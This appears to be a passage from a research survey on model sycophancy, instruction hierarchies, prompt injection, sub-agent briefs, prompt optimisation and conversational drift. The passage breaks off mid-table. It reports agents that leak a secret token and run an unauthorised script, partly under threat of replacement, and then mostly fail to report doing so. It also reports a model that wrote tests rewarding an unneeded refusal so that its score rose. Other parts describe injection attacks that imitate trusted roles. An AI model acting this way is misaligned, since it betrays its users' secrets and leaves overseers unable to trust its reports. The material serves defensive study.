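An example with invented numbers shows what this standard requires. Suppose that an answer has a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. If the user objects to every answer, an objection carries no information and the odds stay the same. If the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection divides the odds by three, to 3 to 1, or 75%. The model should then keep its answer with less confidence. If the chance had started at 70%, it would have fallen to about 44%, and the model should change its mind. Repeating the objection would add little, because a user who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not the answer is right.

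In real conversations, nobody knows these percentages. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat Bayes' rule as an ideal and don't claim that models follow it. *BASIL* (2025) also points out that accuracy is no help on questions without an agreed answer. Most of the moral and political questions that Geng and colleagues used have no agreed answer, so their percentages measure how much GPT-5 changed but not whether it was gullible or open-minded.

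Counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead even when there is a right answer. *FIGS* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna in 55 conversations in which the user introduces valid new evidence partway through. An older benchmark that counts changes of side recorded a flip in 25 of them. The researchers' own judge, which was only another model assessing the transcript, found no fault in 14 of those 25. In most of the other 11, Luna's first answer had been right and the evidence gave no reason to change it. A model may also withdraw its answer without committing to another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that counting these withdrawals as flips can reverse the result of a comparison.

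### Arguments, sources and insistence

An objection from a user combines a claim with social pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the pressure. They instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong answers. In a new session, after a model had answered the question correctly, they showed it one of its own arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers. The rates for the other models ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Longer arguments made two smaller Qwen models change their answers more often but had no clear effect on GPT-5.1.

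When Nikeghbal and colleagues told the models that the argument was their own, written in an earlier session, all seven gave way more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This is partly reasonable, since having once reached a different answer is some reason to doubt the current one. Nothing available to the models indicated that they had written the argument on instruction.

Every argument in that experiment supported a wrong answer, so a model that ignored them all would have come out best. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) proposes a measure that takes the strength of the argument into account:

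S/A = social effect / (|social effect| + |argument effect|)

The social effect is how much more often a model changes its answer when a challenge comes with social pressure than when it does not. The argument effect is how much more often it does so for strong arguments than for weak ones. If pressure raises the rate from 20% to 30%, and strong arguments raise it from 15% to 35%, the ratio is 10/(10 + 20), or about 0.33. A model moved only by arguments would score 0, and one moved only by pressure would score 1. (For pressure from several agents at once, see "How agents in a group follow their peers".)

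Even a hint that an answer is wrong can put social pressure on a model. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, GPT-5.2 abandoned right answers when told it had made an error, but abandoned none when given a critique of its reasoning without that hint. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) isolates the effect of the user's words more strictly by replaying the same conversation with only the user's line changed, in eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. One version of the line supports the model's answer, and replies to that version can serve as a baseline for changes not caused by pressure.

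Shapira and colleagues took questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. They varied whether the sentence attributed that answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, a lookup tool or another source. The models followed credible sources far more often than the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

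The user's approval also seemed to matter little. In some runs, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's claim had about as much effect as in the other runs. This counts against the idea that a model gives in to please whoever is reading. It doesn't rule out that training on human approval created the habit, because a habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

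### Reducing sycophancy without making a model stubborn

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to accept what the context contains, suppressing it could also make a model ignore good information. Shapira and colleagues tested for this trade-off by giving models suggested answers to questions. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

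Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also failed to accept most of the corrections and distinguished less between the two sources. Accuracy doesn't show which model did better, because on these questions a model that always gave in and one that never did would both end up with half of the answers right.

Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried to reduce sycophancy within a single model, using system prompts and, for open models, activation steering. Interventions that reduced deference to the user also reduced acceptance of credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

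The researchers then looked for a cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model they found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. A separate search for the weights behind following credible sources found about a third of the same 1,000, whereas repeating the sycophancy search with different examples found 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviours therefore rely on some, but not all, of the same weights.

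Training could in principle teach a model to distinguish valid corrections from misinformation, provided that it includes examples of both. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on conversations with three turns of persuasion. Both use direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred reply more probable relative to another. The first rewards only resistance to misinformation. The second also rewards accepting valid corrections, so the model no longer does best by always keeping its original answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues for measuring both how often a model abandons a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user supplies relevant evidence.

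Part of the trade-off may come from making models answer too quickly. Lee had Qwen3-4B choose a letter without writing anything first. Steering it against giving in reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee also trained a probe on activations from wrong answers only. It could help predict which right answers a model would abandon after a short reply, but not after a full-length one.

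Shapira and colleagues also told the models to return only a letter in their behavioural tests. Repeating those tests with reasoning allowed would show whether the trade-off persists in larger models. If the trade-off shrinks, letting a model reason before it answers would be a much simpler remedy than retraining it.

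## Whose words a model obeys, and how outsiders exploit it

Models weigh a suggested answer partly by its source, and the source matters even more for instructions. A travel company may tell its assistant to recommend only its own hotels, a customer may ask about other hotels, and a web page the assistant opens may contain instructions too. All this text reaches the model in one sequence of tokens, so the model has to infer which words carry authority.

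### The order of authority

Developers train models to rank instructions by where they come from. Wallace and colleagues described such an instruction hierarchy in 2024, and OpenAI publishes its own ranking in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists four levels for the December 2025 version: root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version, also has a guideline level for defaults, and text from outsiders ranks below all of these levels.

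| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Root and system | Hard rules that neither developers nor users can override |
| Developer | Instructions from the company that deploys the model |
| User | Requests from the person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults that developers and users can override |
| No authority | Tool results, attached files and quoted text |

Some of OpenAI's own policies rank above the user and others rank below. A hard rule should override a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted should generally override a lower-level policy against abuse. According to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, when two instructions have the same level, an explicit one beats an implicit one. If that doesn't settle the conflict, the later instruction beats the earlier one.

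A model can still use information from a text that has no authority over it. The first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instructions in tool results, attachments and quotations as information by default. Because this was only a default, a user could still ask an agent to follow the steps in an installation guide.

The ranking has no obvious place for another model, and OpenAI's message format has no role for one. The same message from another agent would have a user's authority if the programmer put it in the user role, but no authority in the tool role.

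### An instruction in a web page

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a page about bicycle repair, and the page's owner has added a request for any AI reading it to mention the colour purple. The software fetches the page and places it in the context as a tool result. Under the ranking, the model should summarise the repairs without mentioning purple, though it might warn the user about the odd request. If the model does mention purple in the summary, the owner has carried out a prompt injection.

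The model cannot identify the problem sentence by grammar alone, because the rest of the page is also full of instructions, such as loosening the brake before removing the wheel. A good summary will include those instructions. The model has to recognise that one sentence is addressed to it and the others to a cyclist, and it should carry out none of them.

A summary that mentions purple does not prove obedience, either, because priming alone could account for the word. A tester could control for this with a second page that contains the word but not the request:

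effect of the request = P(purple | page with the request) − P(purple | page with only the word)

The same technique can do damage when the model has tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers find a person's location, steal data and turn on a boiler.

### Markers and style

The markers around each message ought to settle who is speaking, because the software writes them and the page's owner cannot. If the markers and the style of a message are separate clues, Bayes' rule gives

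odds of user against tool = prior odds × P(marker | user) / P(marker | tool) × P(style | user) / P(style | tool)

Software that works properly never puts a tool marker on a user's message. When a message has a tool marker, P(marker | user) is therefore 0, and so is the whole product, however much the text sounds like a user. But a model that learns from examples may not treat the marker as decisive. In ordinary conversations, the marker and the style almost always indicate the same source, so the model gets little training in which to trust when they conflict.

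Ye and colleagues tested which clue wins by building role probes, which estimate who a model takes to be speaking. If they had trained the probes on ordinary conversations, the probes could have learned style instead of markers. They avoided this as follows:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text that were not written as instructions.
2. They placed each passage inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. The words were the same every time, so only the markers could distinguish the roles.
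3. They trained a probe to name the role from the activations at each token.
4. They applied the probe to text in which style and markers disagreed.

For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe estimates the probability of each role, such as P(user | hₜ). In a conversation about gardening, the probe gave the tokens in gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought an average 85% probability of being chain of thought. This average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user markers. With user markers, the probe gave these tokens a 2% probability of coming from the user.

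Text in a user's style had a similar effect inside a tool's markers. In three models, the probe gave such text a 79% to 88% probability of coming from the user, compared with 88% to nearly 100% when the markers were correct. Ye and colleagues report that a text's position and any claims in it about its source also influence the result. They call this role confusion.

They conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the activations). This goes further than their results show. In the same three models, the tool markers raised the probability of "tool" from 0–5% to 9–18%, so the markers had some effect. A probe also reads only the feature it was trained on, and a model could represent the markers more accurately elsewhere in its activations. The results do show that the feature most responsive to markers in plain text responds even more strongly to style.

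Ye and colleagues cite studies that moved an instruction from one role to another and often found no change in the output. Researchers could not tell from this behaviour alone whether the models had misidentified the speaker, or had identified it correctly and disregarded the ranking of roles.

To connect role confusion to behaviour, the researchers made 1,000 attempts to get agents to send out private data, using the probe to measure confusion before the model began each reply. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. This result is a correlation, and the more confusing attacks may also have been more effective for other reasons.

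A second experiment gives better evidence that imitating the style of a more trusted role makes attacks succeed. The researchers had another model reword such attacks to remove the imitation but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording might also have made the argument less convincing, but attacks with absurd arguments had worked about as well as those with plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument probably mattered little.

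### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks, with no retries, on an agent that had access to a file of secrets and was asked to summarise a web page. An attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file. Ordinary injections succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Attacks that imitated a more trusted role succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on the same models. The models date from 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is today.

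An attacker who can try again has better odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, because a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, so simple repetition works less well than these figures suggest. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better. According to Ye and colleagues, human testers and attacks that adapt to the model's replies have reached success rates close to 100% on models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests.

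Ye and colleagues think that such models do well on the tests because they have memorised known attacks. A model might refuse to upload a file of passwords because it recognises a familiar trick, without identifying that the request came from a web page. It would then be vulnerable to a new trick, whereas the wording would not matter if it had identified the source. The researchers cite evidence that models detect injections through shallow cues such as particular words. This supports their view, though a model could use both these cues and the source of the request.

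Longer contact also gives outsiders more chances. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa placed thousands of agents in simulated online communities for a simulated month. The agents violated privacy more over many turns of social contact than in single-turn tests. In a study closer to real use, by Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had email accounts, files and lasting memory. An exploratory study like this can find failures that a fixed test would miss, but is less suited to estimating how often they occur.

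### A forum that asked for a secret

In the autumn of 2026, the American company AE Studio tested whether coding agents would break an explicit rule if other agents offered to help them, as described in TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. Nine agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while protecting a secret token, a string of characters that works like a password. They could get the solution from a forum of 24 other agents, but only if they first disclosed the token and ran a setup script.

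In 181 trials, agents disclosed the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. TechRadar does not say whether the ordinary forums demanded the same things in return. If they did not, the comparison cannot separate the influence of a group of agents from the effect of being asked.

Role confusion may have had little to do with the result. The user had asked for a repair and prohibited disclosure, and the forum offered a way to complete the repair by breaking that rule. An agent could know that the forum was not its user and still give the repair too much weight. Both instructions came from the user, so ranking the speakers does not by itself prevent this failure.

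Pressure to finish the task seems to have made agents more likely to run the script. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% of agents without the threat. The overall rate of 24% across 181 trials implies that about 60 trials included the threat, which would give the 15-point difference a margin of error of about 14 points. The threat therefore probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

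GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the disclosures. If those 50 trials were among the 181, the other models disclosed the token about 21% of the time and ran the script about 33% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol might still comply occasionally, since a model that complies 5% of the time has an 8% chance of refusing 50 times in a row.

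A model's price is a poor guide to its resistance, though TechRadar connects the disclosures with cheaper models. The price difference between GLM-5.3 ($1.40 per million input tokens) and GPT-6.1-Sol ($2) is small compared with the difference in their behaviour, which is more likely to come from training.

Training could also make agents too helpful to one another. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to pursue goals together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that a drive to help other agents, learned in training as a subordinate agent, could outweigh a model's other values. AE Studio's results give this idea no clear support, because the OpenAI model was the one that always refused. (For imitation of teammates, see "How agents in a group follow their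 peers".)

ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) quotes a social-media post about another version of the test, in which the agents found only leftover notes. In 49 runs, 80% of the agents opened the forum and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and five ran the script. Most of those that signed up therefore did not break the rule, though the source is second-hand and the counts are small.

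Without being asked, agents reported only 8 of 43 token disclosures and 15 of 117 script runs. (Both totals are higher than the 181 trials could produce at the published rates, so they must include other trials.) When the researchers asked directly, the agents admitted all 43 disclosures and 109 of the script runs. Asking directly at the end of a task would therefore catch most such cases, but an automatic log of the agent's actions would not depend on the agent's answer.

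### Comparing the defences

Training a model on the ranking is the most convenient defence for a company that deploys it, because the protection comes with the model. GPT-6.1-Sol's refusals suggest that a model can be very reliable in a given situation. But tests made up of known attacks cannot show whether the model has learned to identify who is speaking or only to recognise familiar tricks. Developers need to test it on kinds of attack absent from its training and let the attackers adapt.

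Marking untrusted text gives the model a clearer clue about its source, but the role markers, which the company controls, already do this, and Ye and colleagues' probes responded more to style, which the attacker controls. Rewording outside text before the agent reads it would remove some of the attacker's control over style. Ye and colleagues reworded attacks to find out why they worked, and did not test rewording as a defence. The fall from 61% to 10% is encouraging, but 10% is still high, and the model that does the rewording would have to read the attack. Rewording would also not suit computer code or contracts, where the exact words matter.

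Role probes might also provide a warning, since they can measure role confusion before the agent acts. But they need access to the model's activations, and they could raise many false alarms, because a page of customer reviews or forum posts naturally contains text that sounds like a user, even if nobody has planted an instruction in it.

Limiting what an agent can reach works differently, because it reduces the damage when the other defences fail:

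expected damage = P(model obeys the outsider) × damage its access allows

A summariser that can only read a page and write to its user might make a false statement or mention an irrelevant colour, but it cannot upload a file. An access token that never enters the context cannot leak through the agent's messages. In TechRadar, AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, advises people to assume that outsiders can obtain anything a model can access, and to choose carefully where they keep secrets.

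This is harder for coding agents, which often need passwords to do their work. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 2,539 secrets in settings files that programmers using Claude Code had made public. When a programmer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it. Programmers who receive many approval requests may also stop reading them carefully, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard.

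One solution is to have separate software hold the password and carry out a short list of permitted actions when the agent requests them. The agent could then update a database without ever seeing the password, so nothing it read on a forum could lead it to disclose the password. An outsider might still persuade it to make a harmful update, so the list of permitted actions matters as much as the secrecy of the password. Companies can also divide the work, so that an agent that reads outside pages has no private data and cannot send messages out. This is less convenient for users who want one agent to read their email, search the web and reply to strangers, but such an agent would have the combination of abilities that an attacker needs.

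## Models that write prompts for other models

People wrote most of the prompts described so far, but models now write many of the instructions that other models follow. A lead agent splits a job into parts and briefs a sub-agent on each one. An optimiser rewrites another model's system prompt until it scores better on a set of tasks. A monitor reads a conversation and tells one speaker what to do differently in its next reply. How well this works depends largely on what information the writing model has and how much of that information it includes in the prompt.

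### Briefing a sub-agent

A sub-agent sees the brief but not the rest of the lead agent's context. If b is the brief and c is everything the lead agent has read, including the user's request, the sub-agent's answer y is drawn from p(y | b), not p(y | b, c). Two different requests that lead to the same brief therefore produce the same distribution of answers. The sub-agent can only guess or look up what the brief omits, and it has little reason to doubt what the lead agent has added.

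*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how delegation affects accuracy on simple factual questions, such as when a book came out or how fast a country's economy grew. It tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, a lead agent had to delegate the searching to sub-agents that ran on the same model and returned only their final answers. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating agents 66%.

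Bad briefs account for some of this gap. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 instructed its sub-agent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same name. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5's briefs specified what kind of work a title was, they were right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones. When GPT-5 added the same detail to its own searches for new books, it was right 63% of the time. A single agent that guesses wrongly also still has the original request in its context when the search results arrive.

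Such additions often help, so forbidding them would make some briefs less useful. Naming *Sebring*'s author, for example, led a sub-agent to the right book. A lead agent could instead copy the user's exact words into each brief and mark its own additions as guesses. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this approach.

Information also gets lost when sub-agents report back to the lead agent. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for agents that had to delegate. The lead agent often received no report of the blocked page and sent further requests that failed for the same reason. Stojanovska and colleagues then told sub-agents to report blocked pages. On questions about recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. With 30 prompts per condition,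 each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so chance could explain either change.

A brief can also fail by paraphrasing a detail that has to be exact. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build software agents for simulated businesses, with a lead agent interviewing the customer and a sub-agent writing the code. Attached documents arrived in a field called "file_data". In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 had this name but described the document's text to its sub-agent only as "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent's code looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to check.

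The field name was left out in this way in 29 of 292 builds, 24 of them on the contract-checking task. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never left it out, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 8 of the 18 builds that needed it. On the contract-checking task, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Weaker models left the name out more often and probably wrote worse programs anyway, so the omission may not explain the whole difference. Srivastava and colleagues could count this error because a field name is either in the brief or not. They consider most other lost context hard to measure. They plan to give sub-agents the specification as a file.

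A brief can omit limits on what an agent may do as easily as it can omit facts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns that permissions may be misinterpreted as a task passes from a user to a supervising agent and then to other agents. If a user forbids an agent to contact customers and the agent leaves this out of its brief to a sub-agent, training models to rank instructions by their source would not help, because the sub-agent never received the instruction.

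### Improving a prompt by trial and error

A lead agent usually writes a brief once, whereas an optimiser can test a prompt and rewrite it many times. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced an early method called OPRO, in which a model receives a task description, a few examples, and earlier prompts with their scores, then tries to write better ones. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which reported limitations with smaller models, ran 100 rounds, each time giving the model the 20 best prompts so far and requesting eight new ones. The scores showed which prompts had done well, but not why the others had failed.

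Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had the optimiser read the failures too. Their method looks for the prompt π with the highest average score on n examples,

π* = argmax over π of (1/n) Σᵢ score(answer to example i, given π)

and works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and score a simple starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt to improve. Every prompt that does best on at least one selection example is eligible, unless another prompt does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The more examples a prompt leads on, the likelier its selection.
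3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback examples, and record the model's reasoning, tool results and scores, along with any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
4. Have a model read this record, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on the selection set.
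6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The selection rule in step 2 keeps useful ideas from prompts that are mediocre overall. Suppose one prompt does best on nine examples and another does best on a tenth example, which the first gets wrong. Even if the second prompt has a much lower average, the method will still build on it about 10% of the time. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best prompt so far.

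One of the test tasks, HotpotQA, has questions that require information from more than one document. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version fills most of a page. It instructs the model to search for what the first document lacked. For example, if that document gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's prompts raised the HotpotQA score from 38% to 69%. Another task tested briefing directly, by having a model delegate work without revealing private information, and the score on that task rose from 79% to 94%.

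Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
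| PUPA (delegating without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA needed between 1,839 and 7,051 trial runs per task, and GRPO had 24,000. GEPA's advantage was largest on the two tasks that involve finding documents, where a written strategy can help a lot. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where instructions may help less. The comparison also favours the method that learns faster. Agrawal and colleagues say that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs, and with that many, GRPO might have caught up.

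### Using a tuned prompt on another model

GEPA used Qwen3 8B to write prompts for Qwen3 8B. The same prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini. Later results are mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to another model improved that model's puzzle-solving in 31 of 49 cases and worsened it in 16. A weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried prompts tuned for each of eleven models on the other ten, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

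A likely explanation is that a tuned prompt contains two kinds of advice. Facts about the task, such as the tip about parishes and regions, help any model that can follow them, while corrections for one model's typical mistakes may confuse a model that doesn't make them. *APO-DD* (2026), a study of sorting busy group chats into separate conversations, offers some support for this. When prompts were tuned on Qwen3.5-9B, the rewritten task instructions usually helped Gemma-4-12B too, but changing how the chat was presented mostly made Gemma perform worse than it did with the original prompt.

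Prompts made of examples can be even less predictable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that examples shortened for gemma-2-9b-it gave five other models an average accuracy of 96.7%, while those shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five.

Even when a prompt transfers well to a new model, a prompt tuned on that model tends to do better. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts for questions about images scored 71.5% to 73.1% when moved to a new model, while a prompt tuned on that model scored 75.0%. A company that replaces its model should therefore test the old prompt against both a simple one and a newly tuned one.

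### Corrections in mid-conversation

A monitor writes prompts during the conversation, whereas an optimiser finishes before the prompt is used. Leins and colleagues used a monitor in an experiment with simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms, for a maximum total of 54. The first rating served as the target. If a later total differed from it by about 4.3 points or more, the monitor received the character description, the last four messages, and the target and current rating for each symptom. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the student which behaviour to show more or less of in the next reply.

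The table compares these corrections with the full description and the two-sentence reminder, each inserted either on a schedule or only after the rating had drifted.

| Text inserted | Timing | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Full description | Scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 |
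| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Monitor's correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The 87% reduction reported earlier for the monitor's corrections refers to the rate of decline from the second rating onward, because no correction could take effect before then. Over the whole conversation, the average rating fell by 19.9 points without any intervention and by 7.7 with the monitor, a 61% smaller drop.

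Intervening only after the character drifted worked no better than intervening on a schedule, and it didn't save effort. With the same intervention texts, drift-triggered conversations had a median of four or five interventions, compared with three in each scheduled conversation. Unlike a trigger, a schedule can act before the character slips. Leins and colleagues tested only one drift threshold, so a different one might work better.

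The content of the inserted text mattered more. The reminder referred the model back to a description it already had, and repeating the description only moved that description closer to the next reply. The monitor added new information by telling the model which symptoms had faded. It also had an unfair advantage, because its corrections targeted the same 18 ratings the researchers used to measure success. A student told to fidget will score higher for fidgeting whether or not the portrayal is more convincing. And because the target was the model's own early behaviour, the monitor would preserve a portrayal that was wrong from the start. A fairer test would have a monitor give corrections on a schedule and have people score the portrayals on a different questionnaire.

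### When the score is wrong

GEPA's formula contains only the score, so an optimiser will keep any wording that raises the score, including wording that defeats the purpose of the task. The builders in Srivastava and colleagues' study also revised their agents against tests they had written themselves, typically with seven or eight cases. Of 132 builds, 86 reached a near-perfect score on their own tests. Among 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores on the model's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while scores on the researchers' hidden tests rose by 3.2.

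In one build, GPT-5.5 assumed that a bank's assistant could not look up customers by email, although the bank's software allowed it. It wrote a test that rewarded asking for a customer number instead, then made the assistant refuse to look people up by email. Its own score rose from 0.785 to 1.0, but the assistant completed only 5 of the researchers' 97 tasks. (The refusal explains only some of the failures. GPT-5.5 did almost as badly on this task without optimisation.)

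An advantage of prompt optimisation is that people can read what it produces. Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA to tasks whose scoring had loopholes, and the resulting prompts described in plain language how to exploit them. Deleting those passages before using the prompts improved the results. They reason in their post, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, that any strategy GEPA learns must be stated in the prompt. Reinforcement learning would store the same strategy in the weights, where people can't simply read and delete it.

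But a readable prompt can still have an effect that no reader would expect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that made a model do worse. It produced a prompt with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so the model may have solved many of the problems and failed only to report the solutions. A reviewer might delete the trivia as irrelevant but could hardly have predicted this result, whereas running the prompt on a few questions would have revealed it. (For searches that produce self-spreading messages, see "Ideas and goals that spread from model to model".)

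Human review works best when the reviewer knows something that the writing model did not. Someone familiar with the bank's software would have spotted the false assumption about email, and anyone who compared the user's question with GPT-5's brief would have noticed that a novel had become a song. A person can check a system prompt once, before thousands of conversations use it, but can't read every brief that a lead agent sends. Software would have to compare most briefs with the user's request, checking first for missing names, numbers and prohibitions.

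## Two models in conversation

When two models converse, each model's output becomes part of the other's context, so they influence each other, whereas the influence is mostly one-way when one model briefs another. If one model departs slightly from its role, style or subject, its partner becomes more likely to do the same, and the partner's departure then influences the first model in turn.

A little arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose that the first model reproduces any deviation it reads at a times its size, and the second at b times. After one full exchange, a deviation of size d has become

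d′ = a × b × d

If a and b are both 0.8, about a tenth of the deviation is left after five exchanges. If both are 1.2, it has grown sixfold. A person who mostly ignores the deviation might have a b of 0.2, so it would vanish almost at once, even if the model exaggerates everything it reads. Real deviations last longer than this formula implies because each model also rereads its own earlier deviations.

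### A buyer who starts selling

Suppose one agent has to buy 20 office chairs from another. The seller offers the chairs at $90 each, with delivery on Tuesday. The buyer replies, "Great, so that's 20 chairs at $90, arriving Tuesday." People who take orders talk like this more often than buyers do. The seller answers, "Perfect, thank you!", as a customer might. The buyer then writes, "I've saved your order. Would you like to add armrests?" The seller says yes, and the buyer quotes a price.

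If the buyer treats its context as evidence of who is speaking, Bayes' rule describes how it slides into the seller's role. Suppose the odds that it writes as a seller start at 1 to 50, and its summary and the seller's thanks each fit a selling role three times better than a buying one. The odds are then 9 to 50, a probability of about 15%, so the buyer is still unlikely to offer armrests. Once it does, the offer is strong evidence for the selling role. If the offer fits that role ten times better and the acceptance fits it five times better, the odds rise to 9 to 1. The person who wanted the chairs would have objected but isn't reading the conversation.

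Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, measured how often an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's, which they call echoing. A customer agent and a seller agent negotiated over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each had private instructions, its own tools and a score to maximise. One customer, for example, was instructed to get a king-size bed for at most $150 a night and gained a point for every dollar saved. The researchers tried 22 customer settings (models at different levels of reasoning) against three sellers, in over 2,500 conversations.

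GPT-4o judged each completed conversation, using a description of the two roles. It identified whether either agent had spoken from the other's side and, if so, which agent and in which message this began. A customer who said "We have availability" would count as echoing. The table shows how often the judge found echoing, including in a fourth setting, in which a patient consulted a doctor.

| Customer or patient model | Sales conversations | Medical consultation |
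|---|---|---|
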